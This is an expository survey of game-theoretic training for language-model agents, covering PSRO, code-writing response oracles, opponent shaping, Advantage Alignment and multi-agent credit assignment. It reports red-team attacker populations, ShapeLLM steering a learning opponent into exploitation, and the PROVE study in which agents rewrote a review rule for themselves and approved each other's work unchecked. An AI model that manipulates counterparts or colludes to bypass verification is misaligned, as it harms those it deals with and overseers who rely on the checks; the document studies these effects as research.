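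In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested whether PSRO prevents cycling when a language model chooses the strategies. They told Llama-2-70B what its opponent was likely to play and asked for a reply, without changing its weights. One game was Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. When the model responded only to the previous round's strategy, its play repeated every three rounds, and an opponent who knew its current strategy could always win, which is an exploitability of 1. A version using PSRO reduced exploitability to 0.27.

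A simpler loop, which responded to an even mixture of all earlier rounds, did slightly better at 0.22. It also did better in a game about ordering tennis players (0.09 against PSRO's 0.6), but PSRO did far better in an auction (0.059 against 0.63). Keeping old strategies evidently helped in Blotto, with or without a solver to weight them. When the researchers started dropping strategies from the PSRO population to save computation, its exploitability quickly rose again.

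### What the solver doesn't fix

PSRO stops the cycling, but in games that aren't zero-sum it has no way to select a good equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a population that starts with only stag or only hare stops growing at once, because each is the best response to itself. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a population that starts with cooperation adds defection and settles on it. All three of Kempinski and colleagues' loops reached zero exploitability in that game within two rounds, which means they learned to defect.

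Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues warn that when a game has more than two players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, each new policy can become too specialised against one equilibrium. They therefore give every policy in the population at least a small probability in the mixture, so that new policies also train against opponents that would have little or no probability in the equilibrium.

### Tones and arguments as moves

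*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) applies solvers to conversation by treating an instruction to the model as a move. In a fruit-trading game, for instance, a player can tell its model to write in a calm, assertive or submissive tone. A PaLM 2 model writes a message for each possible instruction at each turn, which produces a tree of conversations. A second model estimates what both players earned in each finished conversation. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method from poker that was also used in Werewolf, then sets the probability of each instruction at each point in the tree.

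They generated 200 games from three domains. The third column below shows what a player gains by following the solver when its opponent gets no instructions. The last column shows what players could gain by abandoning the solver's advice when both follow it.

| Domain | Moves | Gain from following | Gain from abandoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue from logic, authority or emotion | 0.106 | 0.024 |
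| Scheduling a meeting | Propose a particular day | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | Calm, assertive, submissive or any tone | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Following the solver therefore helped in all three domains, and players had little reason to stop. However, the last column covers only alternatives on the list, so it doesn't account for messages that no listed instruction would produce.

The moves were also less distinct than their names suggest. A model correctly identified the intended tone of a fruit-trading message 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and only 17 percent of the time when the tone was submissive. The judge's payoff estimates for completed fruit trades were off by an average of 14 percent of the possible range, and in one unfinished negotiation the judge reported a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries that had not happened.

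Gemp and colleagues used PSRO to expand the original list of tones. The language model proposed new tones, and the researchers tested each one against the current equilibrium and added the best to the list. In fruit trading, this added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The equilibrium favoured a submissive tone at first, but by the end it was mostly a mix of assertive, angry and enthusiastic tones.

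The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, instead selected "calm" from the same final table. Gemp and colleagues suggest that two calm players may earn more in total. If so, the usual equilibrium led to needlessly hostile bargaining, and a different solver could avoid this without any new strategies. Both players would still have to accept that solution, because either might gain by getting angry.

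Solving a new tree for every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a small network to predict the solver's choices. In equilibrium, players choosing between the language model guided by this network and the unguided one would pick the guided model 76 percent of the time in fruit trading but only 44 percent in scheduling. The language model's weights never changed.

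### Writing the best response as a program

A strategy can also be a program that a language model writes once and that then plays without the model. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach, called LLM-PSRO, and demonstrated it on checkers. Each round, the model receives the code of all the current programs and the probability of playing each, and writes several new programs meant to beat this mixture. LLM-PSRO adds the one with the highest win rate to the population.

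Bachrach and colleagues started with three checkers programs and ran five rounds, using a language model with 7 billion weights. At the end, the original three made up three eighths of the population but held only about a quarter of the equilibrium's probability, averaged over 20 runs, so the newer programs were somewhat stronger. The programs played only one another, so the results don't show whether any of them was good at the game.

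Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, added outside tests and a way to improve each program before it joins. Their method, CSRO, was developed at Google DeepMind and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contains the rules of the game, a description of the functions the program can call, and either the opponents' code or a written summary of it. The summary keeps the prompt short when there are many opponents. The researchers ran 20 rounds with each of three methods:

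- In the zero-shot method, the first program that the model writes joins the population.
- In linear refinement, a program that loses to the current mixture goes back to the model with its score, up to ten times.
- AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system, keeps several groups of programs, has the model modify the promising ones and scores each new version against the mixture.

The first test was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 rounds, against the 43 competition programs that Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues used to measure exploitability. The table gives the average points won per match and the points lost to the most damaging opponent.

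| Player | Average gain | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, zero-shot (summaries) | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| CSRO, linear refinement (code of top five opponents) | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve (summaries) | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting every move | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |

CSRO did far better than PSRO with neural networks, but PSRO is a weak baseline, because a player choosing at random would roughly break even. Contextual regret minimisation, a self-play learner with no language model, had a higher average gain and a smaller worst loss than any CSRO version in the table. Gemma also won more on average, just by predicting the opponent's next move from the match history.

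AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss of the CSRO methods, but the standard error is about 20 points, so this lead is uncertain. Its average gain may be low because weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium as the population improves, so the search no longer rewards exploiting them.

Information about the opponents clearly helped. When the model wrote programs without it, the worst loss was 614.2 points. The best single program came from a run of linear refinement and won an average of 238.3 points, enough to finish between second and third in the original competition. It combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent and gives much more weight to those that have recently been right. The same settings averaged 167.7 points over five runs, so luck also contributed to this program's score.

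### Better results in poker

The second test was Leduc hold'em, with 100 hands per match. One opponent played a precomputed equilibrium strategy, one always called and one folded whenever it could. The table shows the average return against each.

| Player | Equilibrium | Always calls | Always folds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, zero-shot | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| CSRO, linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
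| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| Equilibrium player | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

More refinement brought the programs closer to breaking even against the equilibrium player. AlphaEvolve's programs also won much more than the equilibrium player did against the opponent who always calls. Subtracting the worst loss from the average gives scores of 44.9 for AlphaEvolve, 39.8 for the equilibrium player and 34.0 for linear refinement, so the ordinary solver's equilibrium player still beat two of the three CSRO methods on this measure.

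The programs earned more because they adapt to the opponent. The most successful one estimates how often its opponent folds. Suppose the pot holds 6 chips, a raise costs 4, and the program has a 20 percent chance of winning if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds, the program wins 6 chips. If the opponent calls, the program loses an average of $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$ chips. Raising is therefore profitable if the opponent folds more than one time in six. Against an opponent who always folds, the program learns to raise with any hand.

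An opponent could try to mislead such a program by folding often at the start and calling later. None of the three test opponents tried anything like this. Hennes and colleagues say the programs have low exploitability, but a trained attacker might win more than the equilibrium player's 4.4, particularly if it could read the program's code.

### Populations of attackers and defenders

In safety testing, developers often train one model, the attacker, to draw harmful replies out of another, the defender. If the defender is frozen, the attacker tends to repeat whatever works. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which more than half of an attacker's questions were about stealing. A defender trained on those questions may learn little about other topics.

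Ma and colleagues instead train both attackers and defenders over conversations of several turns and keep a population of each. They treat each model as a strategy in a game between the two populations, solve the game for an approximate equilibrium, and train new models in response. They also use a measure of diversity to encourage new attackers to differ from existing ones. The strategies in a PSRO-type method like this one can therefore be fine-tuned language models, as well as programs and prompts.

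They also report that many of the game's strategies of middling strength beat one another in cycles. This is a good reason to keep a population of models, since a defender that trains only against the newest attacker can forget how to handle an older one. The convergence proof still depends on finding good responses, and the defender never trains against an attack that no model in the population discovers.

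### What about the strategies nobody wrote?

The main objection to all of these methods is that they find an equilibrium only among the strategies the language model has written. Rock-paper-scissors shows how serious this can be. Suppose the model writes rock and paper but never scissors. The equilibrium of the resulting payoff table is to play paper every time. Neither strategy in the table beats paper, so its exploitability within the table is zero, yet anyone who plays scissors wins every round. The clusters of statements in Werewolf have the same weakness.

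Kempinski and colleagues prove that a version of their loop reaches an equilibrium if the game is finite, the loop keeps running and the model has a nonzero chance of suggesting each strategy. But common ways of generating text cut off unlikely words, which can reduce that chance to zero. Even a nonzero chance may be too small to help much. If a model suggests scissors 5 percent of the time, the probability that 20 independent requests all miss it is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent. With 100 requests, the probability falls to 0.6 percent, but a model may suggest a winning program of several hundred lines far less than 5 percent of the time.

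Growing the list is therefore a partial answer, and its success depends on which strategies are added. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied rules that choose the mixture to train against using only the current table. They prove that for any such rule, there is a game in which the loop either fails or has to add every strategy. In some of these games, the equilibrium uses only three of 100 strategies, and a rule with access to the full game would find it within five rounds. Each of these games is a worst case built to defeat a particular rule, so typical games may be much easier.

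Their remedy is to judge a population by the exploitability of its best mixture when opponents may use any strategy in the game:

$$\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \text{exploitability}(\sigma)$$

where $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of mixtures of the policies in the population $\Pi$. With only rock and paper available, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors each gain 1/3 against it, whereas scissors gains 1 against the table's own equilibrium. The method trains responses to several different mixtures and adds the one that most improves this measure. In several zero-sum games, it reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO with the same amount of play. But someone still has to find the outside opponents, and Zhang and colleagues do this by reinforcement learning, not by asking a language model.

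Replies can also be chosen for variety. Bighashdel and colleagues describe methods that reward a new policy for behaving differently from the old ones or for producing a different pattern of wins and losses. In CSRO, linear refinement with opponents' code had a worst loss of 37.7 when the model was given the top five opponents, and 183.2 when it was given only those with enough probability in the equilibrium. With written summaries, the order reversed: the worst loss was 185.2 with the top five and 137.0 with the equilibrium opponents, and the uncertainties were large. Pursuing variety for its own sake can also fill a population with strategies that are different but bad.

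Testing against outside opponents reveals some weaknesses that testing within the population misses. This is the best feature of CSRO's experiments, and it revealed the weaknesses in rock-paper-scissors. In later work, Li, Schultz and colleagues used language models to write general search methods for games, then tested these methods on unfamiliar games against 15 established search programs. During development, each champion became the opponent for the next stage. This makes the opposition steadily harder, but training against only the latest champion removes PSRO's protection against cycles.

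Bighashdel and colleagues cite a more modest description of the result, a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, which means "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium). When a language model writes the strategies, the resources include the model, the prompt and the number of attempts, so a stronger model might refute the same equilibrium on its first try.

### How much does it cost?

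The table of results grows quickly, since it has $K^n$ entries when each of $n$ players has $K$ policies. Twenty rounds of CSRO produce 21 programs and 210 pairings, which is manageable. In a seven-player game like Diplomacy, 21 policies per player would give about 1.8 billion combinations. Each entry also requires many games to average out luck. LLM-PSRO played 1,000 games per pairing, or 28,000 in total for the 28 pairings among eight programs.

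Programs make this practical because they can play without calling the language model. With linear refinement, CSRO needs at most 11 attempts per round, so writing all the programs for 20 rounds takes at most 220 calls. Gemma needed 1,000 calls to play a single match of rock-paper-scissors. AlphaEvolve uses more calls than linear refinement because it keeps modifying many programs at once.

Conversations require much more computation. With four possible tones for each of four messages, Gemp and colleagues' method would have to follow $4^4 = 256$ conversations to their end, even if the model wrote only one message for each instruction. Four more messages would raise that to 65,536.

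With fine-tuned models, every best response must also be trained. If each took as long as one run of Piche and colleagues' attack on GPT-OSS-120B, twenty best responses would need 1,120 GPU-hours, far less than GameSmith's self-play runs. The models would also have to write 210,000 messages to fill in the table, if each of 210 pairings held 100 conversations of ten messages.

For small models and two players, then, the compute required doesn't by itself rule out PSRO. Bighashdel and colleagues describe reducing it by training policies in parallel, storing them all in one shared network, and using an even mixture of past policies, which needs no payoff table. For language models, the harder problem is probably the quality of each best response, because when a reinforcement learning run fails to find a winning strategy, researchers can't tell from the run whether one exists.

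## Can models be trained to cooperate without being exploited?

Equilibrium solvers can make an agent harder to exploit, but in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma they also lead it to defect. In a repeated social dilemma, an agent needs to cooperate with partners that reciprocate and to stop when they don't. Small language models trained with a method called Advantage Alignment have learned to do roughly this, although about a quarter of the runs failed and the method has worked on only one family of models.

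### Rewarding the total

The simplest remedy for defection is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs. Piche and colleagues tried this in Trust-and-Split, the game in which two players divide ten coins that are worth more to one of them. Agents trained on the sum averaged 49.9 points each when they played together, out of a possible 50. Against agents trained selfishly, they averaged 17.5 and the selfish agents averaged 50.6. A cooperator that keeps the coins it values more would average 25, so the agents trained on the sum must have given up some of those coins.

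This weakness follows from the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while its partner gets nothing. A player rewarded for the sum of both scores receives 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so it should cooperate whatever its partner does. A selfish partner should then defect and take all 4 points. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe this outcome from a test that gave one player the summed reward.

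Training agents to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs requires knowing those payoffs, which is easy when one developer runs all the agents. Rival developers have little reason to train this way, because each would get a higher payoff by training selfishly, whatever the other did.

### Anticipating what the opponent will learn

Opponent shaping, the approach that led more stag hunters to cooperate, lets each agent keep its own reward. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent maximises the return it would get after its opponent's next update, not its return against the opponent's current policy. If the opponent is an ordinary learner with step size $\eta$, this adds a second term to the usual update:

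$$\nabla_{\theta^1} J^1 + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta^2} J^1)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} J^2$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2} J^1$ measures how much the agent would gain from each change in the opponent's weights, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} J^2$ measures how the agent's weights affect the direction in which the opponent learns.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. In matching pennies, ordinary learners fell into predictable patterns, while LOLA agents learned to play heads and tails about equally often. In the Coin Game, about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves instead of reading its weights.

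Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a player gains by switching to LOLA. The table shows a player's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Player's method | Against an ordinary learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earned more in both columns, so two selfish developers choosing between these methods would both adopt it. A more elaborate version that anticipated a LOLA opponent earned −1.17 against LOLA, slightly less than LOLA earned against itself. These are the most encouraging results on adoption, but each policy consisted of only five probabilities and the learners had exact gradients.

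LOLA is impractical for language models. Its extra term involves every pairing of one agent's weights with the other's. Two policies with five weights each have 25 such pairs, while two models with 7 billion weights each have about $5 \times 10^{19}$. LOLA also requires the opponent's weights or a good estimate of them, and a rival company is unlikely to share its model's weights.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

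*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced this calculation with a small change to the advantage. The derivation assumes that the opponent favours actions that bring it higher long-run value. An agent can then influence the opponent through what it does next: if it is generous after the opponent's helpful moves, those moves become more valuable to the opponent. The modified advantage is

$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, S_t\, A^2_t, \qquad S_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

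where $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages in round $t$, $S_t$ is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping.

Suppose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both close to 1. A greedy act gives the agent an advantage of 0.3 and the other player an advantage of −0.8. A generous act reverses both signs.

| Act | After good rounds ($S = +0.5$) | After bad rounds ($S = -0.5$) |
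|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.3 + 0.4 = +0.7 |
| Generous | −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1 | −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7 |

Training therefore makes the agent cooperate when it has been treated well and retaliate when it has been treated badly. In the first round, $S$ is zero, so only the agent's own advantage counts. Trained agents still cooperate in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, presumably because $A^1$ includes later rounds, in which a reciprocating partner would punish them for defecting first.

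The sum $S$ is a crude measure of how the partner behaved, because it is also positive when the agent has just profited from its own greed. With more than two players, the version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) multiplies each of the other players' advantages by the same $S$, so one defector could lower $S$ and lead the agent to punish partners who had cooperated.

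Setting $\beta$ also requires care. With a small $\beta$, agents become greedy, as in ordinary training. With a large $\beta$, Piche and colleagues found that agents could raise the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. For example, with $\beta\gamma = 4$ and $S = -0.5$, an act that hurts both agents, lowering the agent's own return by 1 and its partner's by 0.8, still scores $-1 + 4(-0.5)(-0.8) = +0.6$.

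### How well does it work on language models?

Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, along with their usual same-seed baseline and an agent buffer. The buffer stored earlier versions of the model, which served as the opponent in about half the games. Storing many versions took little space because training changed only a small set of added weights.

The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the standard deviation over eight runs.

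| Training | With its own copy | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27.5 ± 0 | 27.5 ± 0 | 27.5 ± 0 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |

The agents lost little to greedy opponents and cooperated well with their own copies, but the spread of 8.5 covers two different outcomes, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two stayed near 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. In Split No-Comm, the game without talking, the agents scored 109.8 ± 17.5 in self-play, out of a possible 127.5, and two runs also got stuck at the greedy level. Against greedy players in that game, the agents earned 82.0 and their opponents 86.5.

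The failures were partly technical. In the poor runs, the probabilities computed during training drifted from those used to generate the replies. The updates became unreliable, and the models often stopped following the required format.

Reciprocity protected the agents from exploitation, but they also took advantage of partners who never retaliated. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 against agents trained on the sum of rewards, which earned 37.1. The gap was wider in Split No-Comm, at 134 to 102.7.

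Piche and colleagues ran a harder test of whether new agents could learn to exploit the trained ones. They froze the trained agents and trained selfish opponents against them, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over eight runs, the opponents learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer increased their reward. Each attack took about 12 hours on one GPU and used only one learning method, so a longer or different attack might still succeed.

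Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Piche and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time, with three runs each, to find out which parts mattered. The scores are for self-play.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
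| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.4 ± 17.0 | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
| No agent buffer | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 0.5 |
| No same-seed baseline | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.3 ± 17.3 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| No shaping term | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 83.5 ± 2.8 | 29.0 ± 0.9 |

Only the shaping term was necessary in all three games. The buffer was essential in Split No-Comm but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. The baseline mattered in Trust-and-Split because hidden hands and free conversation make returns noisier.

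The method has not yet worked on another model family. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so better ones might have worked.

### Would rivals adopt it?

Advantage Alignment needs the other player's rewards during training but not afterwards. A developer can get them without a rival's cooperation by training against copies of its own model, but it has to guess what rewards the rival's agent will pursue.

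The Trust-and-Split scores suggest when adopting it would pay. Suppose a share $q$ of the agents a developer meets use Advantage Alignment and the rest are greedy. Using the method earns more than selfish training when

$$41.6q + 26.2(1-q) > 30.0q + 27.5(1-q)$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 10 percent. The choice of training method is therefore a stag hunt with a large cooperative basin. Training on the sum of rewards instead gives developers a prisoner's dilemma, because selfish training earns more against both kinds of rival (50.6 against 49.9, and 27.5 against 17.5).

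The 10 percent figure is rough because it rests on a gap of 1.3 points, which is no larger than the spread between runs. The 41.6 figure comes from agents playing copies from the same run. Agents from two different companies might reciprocate in different ways and mistake each other's moves for greed, but nobody has tested such pairings.

### Shaping others for one's own benefit

A model that anticipates how its opponent learns can also exploit that opponent. Garcia Segura and colleagues' method, ShapeLLM, trains one model, the shaper, to influence another that is still learning. The two were again copies of Gemma-2-2b and played five 20-round games in a row. The opponent updated its weights after each game, while the shaper updated only after all five, to maximise its total reward. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, so it could track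 changes in the opponent's behaviour.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The opponent ended up earning 0.10 per round, although it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. This outcome is not an equilibrium, and a model that kept learning on its own would probably escape this exploitation. An ordinary learner given a count of the current game's outcomes gained no such advantage, so the extra information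 alone doesn't explain the result.

The last two rows show the same method benefiting both sides. In the stag hunt, ordinary pairs ended up hunting hare in 90 percent of runs, while pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stag. In the final game, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the shaper led its opponent to cooperate too.

ShapeLLM learns from both players' moves and its own reward, without access to the opponent's rewards or weights. A selfish developer would have good reason to use it, so it is more of a threat than a remedy for exploitation. It works by steering how the opponent learns, so it requires an opponent that keeps training on games against it, not a frozen model. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not report what happens when both players use ShapeLLM.

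### Moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for acting morally. A utilitarian reward counts both players' payoffs. A deontological, or duty-based, reward penalises defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The utilitarian reward requires knowing the partner's payoff, but the deontological one requires knowing only its last move. Moral training also made a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with two choices per player.

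*MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to show much generalisation. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* pursued a similar goal without rewards by calculating the choices a moral player would make and training GPT-4o to imitate them. The calculation uses fixed beliefs about how the partner behaves, so the training examples don't teach the model to respond to a partner that turns out to be worse than expected.

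*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but may make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. The utilitarian reward leaves an agent open to exploitation, as any summed reward does. The duty-based rule is safer because it permits retaliation, but by itself it gives the agent no reason to retaliate. A company might adopt such rules because its customers or a regulator want them, but in a purely competitive market it would gain by dropping them.

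### Penalties for being exploited

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, list the unwanted outcomes and subtract a penalty for each. The objective is

$$u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x$$

where $u$ is the agent's payoff, $e$ is how much hostile scripted opponents gain from it beyond a fair amount, $c$ is how readily it colludes with a willing partner, and $x$ is the harm to everyone else. The weights $\lambda$ differ between games.

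The penalty is difficult to apply because GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of games from each game's reward, which cancels any penalty shared by the whole group. For example, two games with rewards of 3 and 1 have advantages of +1 and −1, and subtracting 0.5 from both rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and write that they measure exploitation separately for each game. But their published algorithm computes one penalty per training opponent and subtracts it from every game in the group, so the penalty would still cancel. If the code follows the algorithm, the models learned only from their payoffs.

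Arumugam and colleagues trained two models with about 4 billion weights each, first on expert play and then with this objective. Compared with the untrained models, exploitation by the scripted opponents fell in five of the ten combinations of model and game, stayed the same in one and rose in four. The largest improvement was Qwen's in the prisoner's dilemma, from 5.0 to 1.25. In Kuhn poker, exploitation reached zero for both models, but they faced only two scripted opponents, and Qwen's figure rose to 0.85 by the end of training, above its starting value of 0.71.

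Imitating the experts sometimes made a model easier to exploit. In a negotiation over several items, it raised hostile opponents' gain against Gemma from 0.06 to 6.03, because Gemma learned to concede too much. The later training reduced that gain to 0.14.

Measuring $e$ requires the opponents' payoffs, which a developer has when it writes the opponents itself. Competing developers would willingly adopt the penalty on $e$ because it protects them from being exploited. The other two penalties protect outsiders and can lower profits, so developers would probably leave them out unless required to include them.

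### When cooperation is the problem

Cooperation can also weaken the checks that agents make on each other's work. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents over ten episodes. Each agent solves a task, then accepts or rejects its partner's answer. A reviewer may accept an answer only after receiving the partner's complete work log. In the main test the log is too long to send, so the rule requires the reviewer to reject every answer. However, the game rewards accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones, and 87 percent of answers are correct. Accepting blindly therefore earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule earns 1.3. Untrained agents followed the rule at first, but later wrote themselves notes relaxing it and began approving each other's work unchecked.

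An extra penalty for accepting wrong answers would have to be about 11 times the normal reward to reverse this, and even larger for more accurate agents. Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded the procedure. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1. With the log, a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy either. Messages and private notes share the reward for the verdicts they influence, while the steps that solve the agent's own task earn a reward for a correct answer. After four updates, task accuracy was 86.7 percent with this last reward and 80.8 percent without it.

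After 192 training interactions with Qwen3.6-27B, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0 percent to 1.0 percent, and task accuracy barely changed. When the full log arrived, the trained model accepted as often as it had before training. It still wrote notes relaxing the rule after 32 percent of the rejections it was told were wrong, compared with 78 percent for the untrained model, but it rarely acted on them. The behaviour also persisted when the rule was reworded or the message limits changed, though Luo and colleagues tested only this kind of procedure.

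During training, the method needs the correct answers and a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence arrived, but it does not need the other agent's rewards. It also works when only one agent is trained with it. When paired with an untrained agent, the trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in the same role. But a reviewer that follows the rule scores worse whenever its verdicts are judged only by whether the work was correct. A developer would adopt the method if its customers checked the evidence behind each approval, but would lose business by using it if they only counted correct verdicts.

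## How are teams of cooperating agents trained together?

When a team of agents shares one reward, no agent gains by defecting. The main difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which agent, and which of its messages, made the team succeed. Methods that measure this by rerunning part of the work have improved two-agent teams on maths problems. But these gains are over other ways of training a team, so they don't show whether a team beats a single model given the same computation.

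### When the solver ignores the plan

Suppose a planner proposes an approach to a maths problem and a solver writes the answer. The team earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows four attempts at one problem and, for each, what the solver would have earned without a plan.

| Attempt | Plan | Team's reward | Shared advantage | Reward without the plan | Planner's contribution |
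|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful, followed | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Ignored | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Ignored | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Misleading, followed | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5, so training on the shared reward reinforces the ignored plan in attempt 2 as strongly as the useful one in attempt 1. In attempt 3, it penalizes the planner for a mistake that only the solver made.

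When a solver ignores the plan, a planner that shares its reward gets undeserved credit or blame. This cancels out over many attempts, because the solver succeeds equally often whatever the plan was. The shared reward therefore adds noise to the planner's training but doesn't bias it. The noise becomes a serious problem in long tasks, where a single score at the end gives very little information about any one turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

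### One reward for everyone

The simplest method, multi-agent GRPO (MAGRPO), runs the whole team several times on the same task. It then applies GRPO to the team's rewards, giving every message in a run the same advantage, as in the fourth column of the table.

Training agents together can be unstable. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used MAGRPO to train a two-agent team with replies of up to 2,048 tokens. Late in training, the model moved sharply away from its starting point and its replies ran to the maximum length. That was a single run, but *Dr. MAS*, a method from earlier in 2026, addressed the same kind of instability. It attributes the problem to a baseline shared by agents whose rewards are distributed differently.

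Suppose a team calls a checker only when a draft looks doubtful. If the team succeeds in 80 percent of all runs but only 40 percent of those with a checker, a shared baseline of 0.8 gives the checker's messages an average advantage of −0.4, even if it checks well. *Dr. MAS* normalises each agent's rewards separately, so the checker's baseline would be 0.4 and its average advantage zero. SPIRAL solves much the same problem by using a separate baseline for each of the two roles in a game.

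In many practical teams, a main agent hands out subtasks to sub-agents, which might search the web and report back. M-GRPO assigns credit at both levels. It compares the main agent's attempts at a question with one another, and it compares each sub-agent's work with that of other sub-agents. One attempt may involve five searches and another only one, so the method also has to even out the training batches.

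### Removing an agent

Another approach is to ask how the team would have done without the agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tried this with a "Thinker" that writes out some reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the team's reward and $R_{\text{solo}}$ is the reward when the Solver answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward instead combines the team and solo results.

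The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with GRPO as the training algorithm in both trained versions.

| Model in both roles | Untrained | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

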